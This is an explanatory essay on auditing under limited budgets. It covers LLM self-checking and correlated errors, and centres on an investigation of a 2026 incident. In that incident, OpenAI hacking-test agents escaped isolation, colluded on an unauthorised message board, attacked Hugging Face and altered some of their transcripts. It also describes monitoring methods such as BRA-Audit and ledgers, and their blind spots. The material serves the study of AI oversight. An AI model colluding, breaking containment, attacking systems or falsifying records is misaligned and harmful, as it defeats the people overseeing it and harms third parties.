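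A more serious problem is the assumption that every error is equally easy to catch. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, notes that most readers spot "adn" much more easily than a misspelled German title. Readers tend to catch the easy errors first, so the detection rate falls with each reading. A reader who assumes a constant rate will therefore underestimate how many errors remain. In one of Tierney's cases, the average detection rate is 90% and the rates for individual errors have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. After four readings, 22 times as many errors remain as a constant rate would predict.

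In the report's example, an author who assumes that each rereading catches 40% of the remaining errors rereads five times and expects 0.8 errors to remain. In fact, five remain, and the last three rereadings take more effort than they save. Tierney suggests sorting errors into types with roughly constant detection rates and counting each type separately. If some other check had revealed a few misunderstandings, the author could then see that rereading had never caught one.

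### Memory, self-report or an external log

An agent often has to find out what it did earlier. It can consult its memory, read an account it wrote, or open a log that another system kept. The first two usually take less effort, but they depend on what the agent noticed and understood at the time.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether it made a backup before changing a database. It skips the backup 10% of the time. It remembers making one in 98% of the cases where it did, but also in 70% of the cases where it didn't, because backups are part of its routine. If it remembers making the backup, there is still a 7.4% chance that it didn't.

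| Evidence | Probability that there is no backup |
|---|---|
| The agent remembers making it | 7.4% |
| It also wrote a report from that memory | 7.4% |
| The same report, wrongly treated as independent | 5.4% |
| It remembers making it, and an external log agrees | 0.08% |
| It remembers making it, but the log has no entry | 89% |

The last two rows assume that the log is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent remembers. If a missing backup would mean a loss of 100, opening the log is worth about 7 to an agent that remembers making the backup, minus the small effort of making it if it turns out to be missing.

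An agent's report on its own work adds nothing if the agent wrote it from the same memory it is now consulting. The report is more useful if the agent wrote it straight after the action and has since forgotten the details, but it still can't reveal a mistake the agent never noticed. The same is true of a log the agent writes itself, because that is also a self-report.

External logs also have gaps. A log may show that an agent deleted a file without showing whether the agent knew the file was important. The agent's account may be the only evidence of its reasons. An auditor can check the actions described in that account against the log, and give less weight to the stated reasons if the descriptions are wrong.

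### Language models checking their own answers

A language model can check its own work by answering the same question many times. If it nearly always gives the same answer, developers often take this as a sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this assumption with 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected from the GPT-4.1 family of models. The students asked each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

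Agreement predicted correctness, but weakly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. These are some of the results on GPQA:

| Model | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of these, majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

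GPT-4.1 was more self-consistent than the smaller model but slightly less accurate on the same questions. On 28% of questions, it was confidently wrong for every student who asked. More samples wouldn't have exposed these errors, because the same bias affected every answer. Part of the consistency came from a tendency to choose options in particular positions.

When an auditor asks a model how confident it is, the answer is a self-report. In Ding's test of GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions, the model's stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness, and agreement among its sampled answers had a correlation of 0.31. Fifty questions are too few to show that either measure is better, and Ding could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of them.

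Self-checking has worked better in other tests. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models judge their own answers and compared the resulting scores with a baseline based on the answer's likelihood. For Qwen-7B on the science questions in ARC-Challenge, the baseline scored right answers above wrong ones only 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance, while the self-check did so about 89% of the time. When the model answered only the half of the questions with the highest self-check scores, it was wrong 12% of the time, compared with 27% when it answered 80% of them.

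The smaller Qwen-1.5B improved less, from about 56% to 77%. Its results were mixed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, about the same size as Qwen-7B, wasn't a strong judge of its own answers.

Models are more likely to accept their own mistakes than other models' mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images and had each model judge all of them. All six showed this bias after adjusting for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

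*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that models have a similar bias towards wrong answers from other models in their family. In 108 pairings of models from different families, checking helped less when the two models gave more similar answers. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from a judge in another family.

A self-check can be good at ranking answers and still too lenient to approve them, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Qwen-7B only had to score its right answers higher than its wrong ones, and it could do this well while still scoring many wrong answers high enough to accept. An agent can therefore use a self-check to choose which answers to investigate, even if it shouldn't rely on one to decide whether to release its work.

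An agent checking its own work, like a human author, is more likely to catch a slip than a misunderstanding. This would explain why self-checking did better on ordinary science questions than on questions designed around misconceptions.

The checker also has to be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini had the most trouble finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's, so some of those errors may have been subtle. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker of the three, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, although it hadn't written them.

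### When different models make the same mistakes

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

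A model that grades other models by comparing their answers with its own will accept any mistake it shares with them. Kim and colleagues found that such judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

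An auditor can try to choose a second model whose errors are less likely to match the first model's. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how different two models are by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together produces a file little larger than compressing one alone. The paper also repeats the measurement with the characters shuffled, to adjust for similarity that comes only from how often the models use each character.

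A further test covered 38 models and ten other sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers, scored so that 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing pairs whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as independent.

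### Buying partial checks

An answer may be impossible to verify as a whole but easy to check in part. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which parts to check. The system generates 16 answers to a question about a medical image, lists the claims they make, and records whether each answer asserts, denies or doesn't mention each claim.

Suppose a system must pick one of 16 answers about an image. Nine place an abnormality on the left and seven place it on the right, so checking the side would support one group and count against the other. If all 16 call the image an X-ray, checking that claim can't change which answer the system picks.

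The system starts by giving the most common answer the highest score. It estimates each check's value of information as the expected rise in the highest score, then divides this by the effort the check requires. It runs the check with the highest ratio, updates the scores and repeats. It stops when no check within its remaining effort budget seems worthwhile. The rule evaluates checks one at a time, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss checks that are useful only together.

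Checking individual claims can be much more efficient than checking whole answers. If there are 64 possible answers, one for each combination of six yes-or-no claims, six accurate checks of the claims identify the right answer. Checking whole answers one at a time takes 60 checks for a more than 95% chance of finding it.

The gains in practice were small. With a budget of 16 units, a simple check cost 1, having another model judge a claim cost 4, and having it judge a whole answer cost 8. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

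| Set of questions | Number of questions | Compared with a majority vote | Compared with random checks of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 2,334 | +0.26 | +1.11 |
| PathVQA | 9,903 | +0.43 | +0.29 |
| PMC-VQA | 10,000 | +0.58 | +0.22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | +0.40 | +0.35 |

The full method's improvement over a majority vote was statistically clear only on PathVQA and PMC-VQA, and its improvement over random checks only on VQA-Med. Random checks were a weak baseline on VQA-Med, because they made the system less accurate than the majority vote. They were also limited to claims, while the full method could check whole answers. Zhang and colleagues estimated how reliable each kind of check was from the same questions they used to test the method, which may also have improved its results.

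Most of the checks were weak. On VQA-Med, a model's ordinary judgment of a claim changed the odds on an answer by a factor of only about 1.2, while its judgment of a whole answer changed them by about 2.5. The judge was a larger model from the same Qwen family as the one that wrote the answers, so both may also have been prone to some of the same errors.

On MedXpertQA-MM, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 questions. For 706 of them, none of the 16 answers was right, so no amount of checking could have led the system to a correct choice.

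## Auditing the records of AI agents on a limited budget

An AI agent that works for days can leave a record that nobody has time to read in full. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left more than a thousand such records. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

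Afterwards, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is about three quarters of an English word). The investigators used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to run AI models that helped with the analysis.

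The investigators needed help reading the transcripts. Even if each were only a million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. A model can process text much faster. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, so a single pass over 1.3 billion tokens could in principle take less than four minutes. The investigators could therefore open the sources fairly easily, and were limited mainly by how much they could understand and check.

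### Which transcripts to read

The investigators received the transcripts in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | By searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | As before |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first | By searching the hacking test's transcripts for the main message board's address |

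The first search resembles the ratio rule for finding a fault, which starts where the chance of finding evidence is highest relative to the effort. The search was a sensible way to learn what the attack looked like. But the investigators couldn't use these transcripts to estimate how many agents took part, because they didn't know how many relevant transcripts the search had missed.

On the second visit, the investigators tested this by drawing a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those 15. The 95% confidence interval for that proportion is 4% to 48%, so the set of transcripts seemed to contain less than half of the relevant activity.

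OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the same 15 messages. The first search had missed half of these matches, which made the coverage look lower than it was. With six matches, the interval is 16% to 68%, so this sample no longer settles the question. OpenAI also traced a larger sample of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It found the writers of 25% and, after allowing for missed matches, estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

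These samples were valuable because they changed what the investigators read next. On 3 August, METR had already asked for a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI had said this would take substantial extra time. After METR reported the gap, OpenAI assembled the set of 1,196.

The investigators repeated the test on the larger collection with another 100 random messages. Their AI agents traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them and probably identified the writers of six more. If only the remaining message came from an agent missing from the collection, the 95% upper limit on the share of such messages is 4.7%. METR concludes that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. It estimates that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many of them have gaps.

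Sampling messages is a poor way to find missing agents that wrote very little. If 50 missing agents had each posted one of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, a sample of 100 would have only about an 8% chance of including any of those 50 messages. Sampling the board would also miss agents that communicated only through other channels, although METR believes these channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

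The second search was better for estimating rates because it selected agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anything. From it, the investigators could estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. This rate doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of other agents in the test.

The extra transcripts also made the messages more useful, because a message was often hard to interpret without reading what its writer and readers were doing at the time. All of METR's graphs and most of its analysis come from the last visit, when it had nearly complete sets of both. The first four days were still worth more than their surviving findings suggest, because they also showed the investigators what to ask for.

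### Delegating the reading

The investigators assigned most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On the first visit, these agents often searched random samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour. Samples this small can easily miss uncommon behaviour. If a search of 30 transcripts out of 285 finds no cases, the full set could still contain about 25.

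Later, the investigators ran twelve searches over the whole collection. Each looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans, and rated the relevant passages from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators didn't have time to use much of the analysis from three of the searches, and results that nobody reads can't improve the final decision.

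This work was also hard to check. A person can check a flagged passage by reading it and the text around it, but checking that the model was right to flag nothing may require reading the whole transcript. False alarms are therefore much easier to find than omissions. METR did find some omissions, including a large amount of data that one agent left out of an early graph, which nobody noticed for some time. Another agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

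METR estimates that agents altered small parts of over 7% of the transcripts. The search for these alterations found 96 cases but missed others that the investigators knew about. All the successful alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR can't rule out better-hidden ones.

Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used for the analysis, had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. As with the self-checks discussed earlier, a second reader adds little if it shares the first one's bias. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis but isn't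 confident that it would have noticed one.

The investigators measured the error in one part of the analysis, the timing of actions. The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the AI agents estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In about 139,000 tests where the true time was known, the median error was 12 seconds. These tests came mostly from stretches with many known times, and estimates elsewhere could be wrong by hours. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times as an independent check, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

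METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but it also thinks it couldn't have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. METR doesn't compare its approach with other ways of using those six days, such as reading a few random transcripts closely, so we don't know how far its choices were from the best ones.

### What OpenAI controlled

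OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed with METR on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it directly from those systems. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

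METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

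These terms make the findings harder for outsiders to check. Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so comparing them could reveal something missing from one but not something missing from both. The arrangement was also voluntary. In the inspection games discussed earlier, an auditor deters violations by committing to inspect, but an auditor that needs an invitation can't make that commitment.

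METR didn't accept payment, but it acknowledges it knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. It says this pressure affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

### Placing a limited number of checks

An auditor can also check agents while they are working. This matters when agents pass results to one another, because one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide where to place a fixed number of checks.

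Each check covers the work that led to a particular output, going back to the last outputs that passed a check. The method gives every output a weight:

weight = rounds since its agent's last audit × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

An output's exposure is its own weight plus the weight of all earlier work that reaches it without passing through a check. The method adds up the exposure of every output, then repeatedly places a check where it would most reduce the total.

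Suppose four agents work in a chain, with A passing its result to B, B to C, and C to D. Each agent's last audit was one round ago, so the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. In a chain, the value of the first check is the total weight up to that point, multiplied by the number of later outputs:

| Output checked | Weight up to that point | Later outputs | Reduction in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 12 |
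| B | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first check should go to B. If C's last audit had been five rounds ago, C would have a weight of 10 instead of 2 and would be the first to check, with a reduction of 17. The formula assigns no value to checking D, even though D produces the final answer, so BRA-Audit separately requires a check on the final output.

This is the greedy rule for overlapping sources. In a chain, checks have diminishing returns, so the rule achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction. But this guarantee can fail if the work branches. Suppose A's result reaches D through both B and C. The checks on B and C are then worth more together than separately, because checking only one leaves a path by which A's unchecked work can reach D.

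Wang and colleagues tested the method with 20% of the agents in each system trying to make the task fail. One task used 150 reasoning problems, and the other was to generate research ideas. A score of 1 is the best possible:

| Share of outputs checked | Reasoning score | Research score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.393 | 0.377 |
| 20%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| 40%, chosen at random | 0.820 | 0.821 |
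| 40%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.860 | 0.902 |
| 60%, chosen by BRA-Audit | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.897 |

When 40% of outputs were checked, choosing them by the formula instead of at random raised the score by 0.04 on reasoning (six of the 150 problems) and by 0.08 on research, and used only 2% to 3% more tokens. When no agent was malicious, checking 40% of outputs caused false alarms in about 5% of reasoning runs and 6% of research runs, while checking all outputs raised these rates to 12% and 16%.

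The paper's main efficiency claim is that BRA-Audit uses 17% to 41% fewer tokens than two more thorough methods, in which agents inspect one another's work or debate their answers. On the reasoning problems, it used 21% more tokens than the attacked system did without checks. The experiments don't compare its choices of which outputs to check with the best possible ones, although this would be feasible for a small system, such as one with 16 outputs and six checks, where there are only 8,008 possible choices.

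BRA-Audit also needs a map of which outputs depend on which, and it treats any output that passes a check as reliable. In the Hugging Face incident, many of the agents influenced one another through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. A map of the authorised connections would have omitted that influence.

### Testing behaviour that the logs rarely cover

Reading more logs won't help if they don't cover the behaviour the auditor wants to know about. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) studies an auditor that has logs from an older system and wants to estimate a new system's average performance. The auditor can also run a limited number of extra trials, called *probes*.

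Let d be the share of its time that the new agent would spend taking a particular action in a particular situation. Let q be the share of the combined logs and probes that covers the same action and situation. The method chooses probes to minimise

Σ d²/q,

where the sum runs over all combinations of action and situation. Under certain conditions, the estimate's mean squared error is at most a constant times this sum divided by the number of trials. The sum becomes very large if the new agent would often do something that the data rarely cover.

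For example, suppose a new self-driving system would spend half its time on open roads and half in heavy traffic. The auditor has 100 old records, only five of which are from heavy traffic, and can collect 40 more. If we ignore the differences between actions, we can compare four choices:

| New records | Open road, in total | Heavy traffic, in total | Σ d²/(number of records) |
|---|---|---|---|
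| None | 95 | 5 | 0.053 |
| Same mix as the old records | 133 | 7 | 0.038 |
| Same mix as the new system's driving | 115 | 25 | 0.012 |
| All in heavy traffic | 95 | 45 | 0.008 |

The earlier rule for dividing a sample between equally variable piles applies here, except that the auditor has already collected part of the sample. The auditor should use the new records to supply what the sample still lacks, even though their mix will then be very different from the mix of driving the new system does.

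The auditor can't always do this exactly, because a car may have to cross open roads to reach heavy traffic. Li and colleagues therefore consider only patterns of probes that cars could produce by driving. They also run the probes in three rounds and update the plan after each round.

One test of the method used a driving simulator with real traffic logs from Waymo. With 1,000 logged runs and 50 probes, the method's typical error in the estimated score was 0.011. The error rose to 0.023 when the probes just ran the new system, and to 0.031 when they were partly random. These random probes mostly imitated the driver in the old logs, so they weren't designed to cover much that was new.

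In the tests with 1,000 logged runs, the advantage over simply running the new system was largest with 50 probes. With 200 probes, the errors were almost the same, at 0.0139 and 0.0144. In one test with 500 logged runs and 100 probes, simply running the new system did slightly better, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Given its current estimates, the method finds the exact minimum of its formula. However, the formula is only an upper limit on the error, and these experiments don't compare the method with the probes that would minimise the error itself. The method also assumes that the logs are accurate and that the auditor knows how likely the new system is to take each action. METR's investigators couldn't assume that the logs were accurate, and they couldn't run the main model to measure these probabilities.

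Estimating average performance also differs from looking for rare disasters. A failure that happens once in a million runs barely changes the average, and the method sends few probes to situations the new system would seldom enter. Li and colleagues leave the worst outcomes to future work. Their experiments used simple simulated tasks and driving, so they don't show how well the method works for agents based on language models.

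### Writing a record once for many questions

An auditor may think of new questions after reading the evidence. METR added four of its twelve searches on the last visit, including the one for altered records. Each search required another pass through the transcripts. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this repetition. Without knowing what anyone will ask later, a model reads each transcript once and writes a *ledger*, a short factual account of what the agent did. Another model then answers each question from the ledger alone.

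Nagarajan and colleagues tested ledgers on 300 transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly do something harmful. Without a ledger, checking one transcript against one rule took about 30,100 tokens. Writing a ledger and using it to check the first rule took 34,000 tokens, but each later rule took about 2,100. For eight rules, the total was about 50,000 tokens with a ledger and 240,000 without one.

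A myopic rule would never write a ledger, because writing one adds 3,900 tokens to the first question. But the ledger would save 28,000 tokens on a second question, so it is worth writing if the chance of a second question is above about 14%. The effort of writing it is shared across questions, like the effort of opening the archive that held two files. The saving depends on the questions arriving separately. When Nagarajan and colleagues put ten rules into a single request, rereading the transcript was about as accurate as using the ledger and took a similar number of tokens.

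Accuracy here is how often a model rated a transcript with a violation as more suspicious than one without; guessing would score 0.5. On eight sets of rules, a small model did at least as well with the ledger as with the full transcript, and clearly better on four. One set from SHADE-Arena had rules that combined several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned. The small model scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 with the full transcript, while a larger model scored 0.713 with the full transcript. As with the digest of log A, a limited reader can learn more from a shorter source.

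A simple program that lists the agent's actions can do even better than the ledger if the logs record the details of every action. In a set of customer-service tasks, the program led to a score of 0.963 on rules about single actions, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. But its lists left out the user's messages, and the score was no better than guessing on rules that combined several facts.

Ledgers did much worse when the evidence was in long files or the output of computer commands. On tasks where the agent operated a computer, the score was 0.770 with the ledger and 0.896 with the full transcript. Ledgers also did worse on questions about what a message said. These weaknesses could matter in an investigation like METR's, where agents ran many commands and the meaning of messages was important. The SHADE-Arena transcripts were also much shorter, with a median of 27,800 tokens, so the same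 savings and accuracy may not hold for transcripts with millions of tokens.

An auditor can skim the ledgers first and turn to the full transcript when necessary. In one test on the computer tasks, a specially trained model wrote the ledgers, and the system used the full transcript whenever that model ran out of space, which happened for 9.4% of transcripts. The system scored 0.844 and used 4,400 tokens per transcript to check the rule, compared with 16,800 for reading every transcript in full. However, running out of space is only a rough sign that the full transcript is worth reading, and the experiments don't compare this way of choosing transcripts with choosing the same number at random.

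If the ledger leaves out a fact, every later check of the ledger will miss it, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original transcripts. They didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the model writing the ledger. A ledger may also repeat false entries in the transcripts, because its writer has nothing else to compare them with. An auditor could reread a random sample of transcripts to estimate how much the ledgers leave out, but would need an independent record to find out whether the transcripts are true.
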